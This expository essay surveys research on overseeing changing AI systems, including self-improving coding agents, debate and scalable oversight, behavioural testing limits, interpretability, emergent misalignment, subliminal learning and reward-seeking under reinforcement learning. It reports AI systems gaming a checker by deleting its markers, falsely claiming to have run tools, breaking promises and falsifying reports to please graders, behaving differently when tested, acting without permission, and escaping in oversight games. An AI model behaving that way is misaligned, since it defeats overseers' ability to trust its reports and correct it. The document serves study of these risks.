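Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work. In each round the system does the following:

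1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants.
2. The agent studies records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the surrounding code, such as better editing tools. The system did less well when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive or had the original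 agent make all the changes.

The method assumes that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. This isn't always true. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between how well an agent scores and how much potential it has for further self-improvement. (Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors.)

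Zhang and colleagues also report a failure that matters more for safety. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, when it hadn't. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a checker that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One version scored well by removing the markers, although it was told not to change them, so the checker could no longer detect the fault that remained. The researchers could find out what had happened because they had a record of every change.

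A Gödel machine with the same checker as its goal might have made the same change, after first proving that the change would raise its score. The proof requirement prevents mistakes about whether a change serves the machine's goal, but it doesn't help if the goal is a poor substitute for what people want, which is the concern behind Yudkowsky's second claim.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that can rewrite that procedure may be able to change what counts as an improvement. Wu and colleagues' scheme prevents this by keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach.

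## Whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system

Keeping the evaluator out of a system's reach doesn't help if the system can fool the evaluator. The stepwise plan for aligning superintelligence requires overseers in each generation to judge systems more capable than themselves. Some researchers argue that this can't work even in principle.

### A greenhouse with one fan

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated his law of requisite variety in 1956. It limits what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses.

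Suppose the day's weather would warm a greenhouse by anywhere from 0 to 7 whole degrees, and the gardener can only turn a fan on or off. At either fan setting, each of the eight kinds of weather leads to a different temperature. At most two kinds can therefore lead to the same final temperature, one with the fan off and one with it on, so the eight kinds must lead to at least four final temperatures. The table shows the results for two different fans, each used sensibly.

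| Warming without a fan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fan that removes 1 degree | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| With a fan that removes 4 degrees | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, then *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses leave at least *D*/*R* possible outcomes.

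In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a related theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They count a controller as good if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, so one that reliably froze every plant would qualify. They prove that the simplest of the best controllers always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Their "model" is just this rule for matching responses to states. With the stronger fan, the rule is "run the fan if the weather would add 4 degrees or more", which includes nothing about how weather works. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a controller must contain a detailed model of whatever it controls, though people often read it that way.

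Together, the two results can seem to rule out control of a superintelligence, because it could do far more things than people have responses for, and people can't model a mind that outthinks them. The first half of this argument resembles Ellen's "fundamental inequality" between a controller's few sensors and the countless effects of a machine's parts. Chin and colleagues also make requisite variety a condition of control. They count reaction time and reach as part of it, so Aguirre's slow chief executive also lacks the requisite variety.

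But Ashby's law counts possible outcomes, regardless of which ones matter. With either fan, the greenhouse can end up at four different temperatures, but the stronger fan never lets it warm by more than 3 degrees. If the tomatoes can tolerate that, the gardener has all the control she needs. The second half of the argument relies on the slogan, not the theorem. "Cut the power if the machine opens a network connection" is a good rule, and an overseer can follow it without understanding the machine's thoughts.

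Overseers can also use tools, such as a thermostat that runs the fan while the gardener sleeps. Or they can reduce the variety they face, for example by letting an AI answer only yes or no, which leaves it two possible outputs for each question however intelligent it is. These replies defeat the general argument, but two problems remain. Overseers have to know which outcomes matter, and any tool clever enough to recognise a subtle threat may need an overseer of its own.

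### Checking an answer and finding one

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and this is the main reason to hope that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a formal proof can be hard to find but easy for a computer to check.

Some work can be as hard to check as to do, or harder. A person who plants a flaw in a program needs only one good hiding place, but a reviewer has to search the whole program. Judging whether an economic plan will still look wise in twenty years may be about as hard as writing the plan. Research on "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that may outperform their overseers, therefore looks for ways to break a claim that is hard to check into pieces that are easy to check.

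### Debate

The best-known proposal is *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who has won.

Suppose an AI reports that exactly 500 of a company's 1,048,576 payments are fraudulent, when the true number is 501. The judge has time to examine only one payment. A second AI disputes the report, and the debate goes like this:

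1. The first AI has to say how many fraudulent payments are in each half of the records. Its two numbers must add up to 500.
2. Since the true total is 501, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The second AI picks a half with a wrong number.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half, then with half of that, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds a single payment remains, with a false claim about it. The judge examines the payment and sees that the claim is false.

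If the report had been right, an honest first AI could have given the correct number at every step, and the judge would have found nothing wrong.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei prove a general version of this. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, which a computer can solve in a moderate amount of time. If two debaters play perfectly over a moderate number of rounds, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponentially long. In theory, a weak judge could therefore get right answers to questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

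They call these arguments "analogies only", because real debaters don't play perfectly. In 2020 Beth Barnes identified the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as fatal to the protocols of the time if the debaters are equally powerful but have limited computing power. In the example, the second AI might know that the total is wrong, perhaps because it doesn't match the bank's records, but be unable to count either half, so it would have to guess which half to dispute. If only one half was wrong each time, its chance of guessing correctly through all 20 rounds would be about one in a million.

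Later protocols partly solve this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the honest debater a winning strategy that takes a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, but the method covers fewer problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extends the approach to a broader class of problems under a stability condition, which roughly requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny errors in the individual steps.

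The theorems also assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the possibility that a debater could convince the judge of a true claim while framing the evidence so that the judge draws a wrong conclusion from it. For example, the judge might correctly find that a payment was fraudulent but wrongly conclude that the whole department was corrupt.

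Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several in which people or AI models judged either a debate or the advice of a single adviser, human or AI. The researchers assigned the single adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is still no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight protocol in production.

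### How often the weaker side wins

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or see through a "Houdini". They measured the models' general ability by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead on an Elo scale means winning about 91% of the time.

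For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill as Guard and as Houdini rose with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

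| Game | What happens | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hostile player | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge who can't see the source text chooses between two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The success rate generally falls as the gap between overseer and system widens, and in debate it levels off at about 50%.

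Extra steps can help or hurt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against a system of equal general ability, but the system they need to control is 800 points stronger. In a single step, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. A fifth step slightly lowers the overall chance of success because it adds another chance to fail.

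These numbers are discouraging, but they come from games between models that researchers had told to play a part, and the overseers had no other safeguards. In debate, stronger models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters, while in Backdoor Code greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Even there, stronger attackers succeeded mostly by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight methods in which ability helps the overseer most.

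No study seems to have replaced theirs, and Bengio and colleagues still cite it in the 2026 Singapore Consensus as an example of how to measure nested oversight. But the models in that study are far weaker than today's, so we can learn little about current systems from its percentages. The lesson about repeated risk is more lasting, because if each new generation required a new round of oversight with a 10% chance of disastrous failure, people would probably have lost control by the seventh.

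### Agreeing on many goals

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies a different obstacle, the amount of communication people and AI systems need to agree on what to aim for. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a lower bound on the communication that *N* agents need to reach approximate agreement on *M* objectives with high probability. When there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid this requirement.

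If every situation needed its own objective, there would be far too many objectives to communicate. A world with only 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible states. A direct link between brains and computers wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't reduce the amount of information that has to be communicated.

This is a strong argument against trying to give an AI all human values, one objective at a time, but a much weaker one against oversight, because people can agree with a machine that it mustn't poison a river without agreeing with it about music. Nayebi draws a similar conclusion from a second result. When developers can sample only some of a very large number of possible situations, they will miss rare ones in which a system can earn a high score while doing great harm. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. That is sensible,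 as long as someone can identify those situations in advance.

### Supervisors who need supervisors

An AI overseer also has to be trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that act as overseers, and they call this a core research gap.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks nobody can close this gap. He argues that an overseer weaker than the system it judges can inspect only part of what the system does, and the system could become unsafe in the part the overseer can't see. An overseer strong enough to represent everything the system might do is also a general AI, and his theorem about self-modification implies that nobody can determine in advance whether it will keep supervising correctly as it changes. It therefore needs its own supervisor, which needs another, and nobody has certified the top one, however many there are.

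The second half of this argument assumes that every overseer modifies itself. But the reasoning behind it shows only that an overseer must be able to run any program, which a laptop can do without rewriting its own code. People could keep the overseer fixed and test each replacement before using it. They would have to replace it often enough to keep up with the system it oversees, but nobody would have to predict how the overseer might change itself.

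The argument also depends on the assumption that a supervisor must verify everything the system below it might do, which is rarely true of useful oversight. For example, the filter that replaces every 13 with a 0 keeps the vault shut however the program behind it changes. A chain of supervisors can also end in something simple enough for people to read themselves, such as a 300-line proof-checking program.

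The proof about the weaker overseer relies on a list of checks fixed in advance, so the system can behave well on those inputs and misbehave on others. Random checks make this much harder. If a system misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it. But they would almost certainly miss a system that misbehaves on one input in a billion, and that input might be its one good opportunity to seize power.

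The regress is therefore a real problem for anyone who wants a complete guarantee from a chain of self-modifying overseers. People can still enforce a few important limits, but those limits don't protect against a danger that nobody thought to cover.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a system could still fail 1,000 times a day if it handled a million requests.

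The result applies only to the version tested, under the test conditions. The trials also have to be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two dispositions produce the same behaviour throughout a test, evaluators can't use the test to tell them apart, no matter how different the behaviour they would produce elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, but the paper's simulation shows how large the difference outside the test can be.

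In the simulation, an agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in real use they are there only half the time. One agent is always careful, while the other is careful when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
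|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The dangerous agent had a slightly better test record, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't have exposed it. Removing the guardrails from some of the tests would have exposed it quickly, but only a tester who suspected that guardrails mattered would think to do that.

Santos-Grueiro also proves, more hopefully, that a system can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. For example, suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the system can correctly guess which one it is in at most 60% of the time. Then no action can be more than 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. Realistic tests are therefore worth a lot of effort. But 20 points is an enormous margin if the action could be fatal, and no test can safely give a system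 a real chance to take over the world.

### Looking inside

These limits apply only to evidence from behaviour. Developers can also record every number inside a neural network as it works. No employer has this kind of access to an employee, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn a model's internal activity into text that an overseer can read. They train one model to write a description of the activity and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the information. When they used the method to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so,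 which an overseer reading only its answers would have missed.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so a description can be useful without being entirely right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity into text. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

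Lindsey says this is urgent because overseers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Inspecting a model's internals helps because it can reveal a difference that behaviour conceals. But finding an unspoken thought is much easier than showing that a model has no dangerous ones. Lindsey's team says its tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

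## What experiments show about AI systems as they change

Researchers can find out what a change does to an AI system by running the same tests before and after it. They have done this for several kinds of change, mostly in language models. Some ordinary changes made a model much less safe, while others that looked almost identical did no harm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

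The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking in the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy. A second model rated 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

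The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model's apparent intention in writing the code mattered.

This is a problem for anyone who approves changes in advance. A company that planned to change only how its model writes code might well test only the model's code. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the request, which even a broad test would miss unless it happened to include that word.

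The effect is less common than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. But larger models were more susceptible, so the low rate isn't very reassuring about the most capable ones.

This misalignment also seems fairly easy to reduce. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work in which the model became broadly misaligned only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a smaller number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a single unrelated subject.

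Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it, and the models kept 93% of their task performance on average. But Betley and colleagues had concluded from training one of Alibaba's open models that early stopping wouldn't be enough, because misalignment began to grow after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no run that produced a better-aligned model without sacrificing some of what it had learned.

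These results are consistent with each other if much of the misalignment develops late in training. A developer could then avoid it, but would have to accept a slightly less capable model.

### Agents that change themselves

In those experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed through their own work. They looked separately at an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to do a job).

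To study changes to the model itself, researchers tested systems that set themselves problems and then trained on their attempts to solve them. All of these systems became less safe, even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two systems that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. Another agent, which had learned to use a computer by practising on tasks it kept failing, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

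In an experiment on memory, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that helped. The underlying model didn't change, but the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code when it could read its notes.

An automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for the best workflow for an agent that writes code. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it judged each design by a test score, and safety wasn't part of the score. The winning design had the agent write three answers and then settle on one.

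The table shows the results, along with what happened when the researchers tried a simple repair.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

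The workflow's drop in refusals may come from how it chooses among three answers. Suppose the final step picks a working answer whenever there is one. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three will refuse 0.363³ of the time, or about 4.8%, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, since three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, the calculation shows how a system can become much less safe even though every part works exactly as before.

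Memory can also make an agent unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Shao and colleagues tested this weakness more widely in 40 cases, using memories they wrote themselves. In one, a medical agent remembered that patients had responded well to reassurance, so it told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. Several leading models repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so in any case. The results show that misleading memories are dangerous, but the test did not measure how often an agent would form them by itself.

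When agents built a **tool** for one job and reused it for another, the reuse was unsafe 65.5% of the time on average. When researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and offered them to agents as new tools, the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. Telling it to check for danger first raised that to 69%. These are serious weaknesses, but the experiments had no earlier, safer state of the agents to compare with, so they show carelessness more than a loss of safety.

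None of the repairs in the table brought an agent back to where it started, and Shao and colleagues didn't report whether the repairs would survive further rounds of self-improvement. But if only the agent's memory or workflow has changed, deleting the notes or restoring the old workflow does bring back the original agent, because its weights never changed. The owner then loses whatever the agent had learned.

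### Traits passed on through numbers

Developers also train new models on material that older models produce. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that an older model can pass on a trait this way even when the material has no visible connection to the trait. They call this subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers told a small version of GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

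The researchers repeated this experiment with a GPT-4.1 "teacher" that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the "student's" training data. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment. The student trained on what remained gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

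This is uncomfortably close to the hidden inheritance that Landry and Ellen expect among a machine's parts. A person who inspected the training data would find nothing wrong with it. But the effect occurred only when teacher and student had started from the same model or from closely matched ones. A developer can prevent it by using a teacher from a different model family, though that would be inconvenient for a company that wants each of its models to help train the next.

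*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the network alone. If the title is right, developers could avoid the problem by training the whole network. But the most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, and the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also prove that, under broad conditions, one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be after a full round of training.

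Two studies give a rough idea of how such a trait would change over several generations. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after training on insecure code, and the student trained on numbers from such a model did so about 10% of the time. The student therefore inherited roughly a fifth of the misalignment, although the two studies didn't word their questions identically. If each later student also inherited a fifth, the rate would fall to 2% and then 0.4%. In the earlier model of handovers, *k* would be about 0.2, and the error would shrink toward zero.

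That is mildly encouraging, but it depends on nothing favouring the trait along the way. If misaligned models scored better on whatever the developers measured, the trait could spread instead.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outputs that a grader, usually another program, scores highly. One worry is that the model will learn to aim for high scores instead of doing the task. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

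In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

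They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

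The right-hand column shows that the later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Models can often recognise an ordinary honesty test as a test of honesty, so a developer who ran one might conclude that more training had made the model safer.

The researchers also tested the models on harmless preferences, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, although the evidence was mixed on some sets. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders, the amount of training made much less difference. This suggests the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to everything they read.

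The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This is one person's course project, so it is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning does what OpenAI's did. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce the effect.

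One theory predicts that AI systems are more likely to learn to reason about what their grader wants when their training tasks are varied. Suppose a system trains on ten kinds of task. Writing tidy code might earn a reward in only one of them, while working out what the grader wants could help in all ten, so training would reinforce the second habit far more often. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simplified mathematical model, where sufficiently varied training can make grader-directed reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

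Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to replace such arguments with measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This selection of traits resembles the selection among parts that Landry and Ellen describe, except that developers choose what to reward. If developers could see which part of the training was spreading a bad trait, they could change that part instead of punishing the bad behaviour afterwards, which might teach the model to hide it.

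### Keeping a goal through a long task

An agent can also lose track of its goal during a long task, without further training. In 2025, researchers found that agents could drift away from their instructions when something pushed them to. Newer agents seem better at resisting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which agents had to make as much profit as possible for a hedge fund. Recent models mostly stuck to this goal under pressure to abandon it.

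But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A company that replaces an old model with a better one halfway through a job could therefore keep the old model's mistakes. It might do better to give the new model a fresh statement of the goal and as little of the old record as possible.

Drift is hard to catch because each step looks reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. It trains a second agent to notice drift and correct it while the first agent is still working.

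An agent's ability to hold its goals consistently can also carry a safety risk. *Inherited Goal Drift* acknowledges that an agent that can't stick to a goal for long can't carry out a long deception either.

### A better model, then a worse one

Companies change their systems most when they release a new generation, and some new generations have been safer by their makers' measures. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly harder to trick into breaking its rules, including over long sessions.

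This is evidence from a large sample that safety can improve along with capability. But it comes from the company that made the model, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

On 28 September 2026, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI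 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

A check between versions stopped a release, at considerable cost to the company that ran it. This is the best example so far of a leading AI company applying the "no worse than the last version" standard. It also shows that developers can't count on each version being safer than the one before, even after a clear improvement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

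The check worked because the model's faults showed up in tests. But OpenAI ran it only after building the model, and the company has been moving some of its checks earlier. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August, under stricter requirements. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper also says that making this documentation as rigorous as that for aircraft is still an aspiration.

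### How far the results carry

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The organisation now puts more effort into studying how trends in training affect behaviour. That seems sensible, because a figure like 20% or 87% describes only the model tested, while a trend may continue in later models.

The trends are mixed, so extrapolating from only one of them could mislead. Larger models were more prone to broad misalignment after narrow training, and longer reinforcement learning made o3 focus more on its grader. But newer agents stick to their goals better, and GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags than the model it replaced.

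The experiments support part of Landry and Ellen's argument. Ordinary changes have side effects that nobody chose, and some of these pass from one system to the next without leaving a visible trace. But none of the systems made its own parts or ran without people, and the researchers could compare each changed system with the original and go back to it. With self-sufficient machinery, there might be nobody able to do either, so we can't tell from these results whether its side effects would build up until they killed us.

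No one tested a system far beyond human ability either. The study of o3 comes closest to addressing Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, because it examines why a model behaves well. A model that keeps its promises only because it thinks the grader rewards honesty has no reason to keep them once no grader can affect it. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training might not fix this, because it could just teach the model what graders want to see in safety tests. Researchers could find out whether that happens without a superintelligence, by running the same experiment on a model before and after its safety training.
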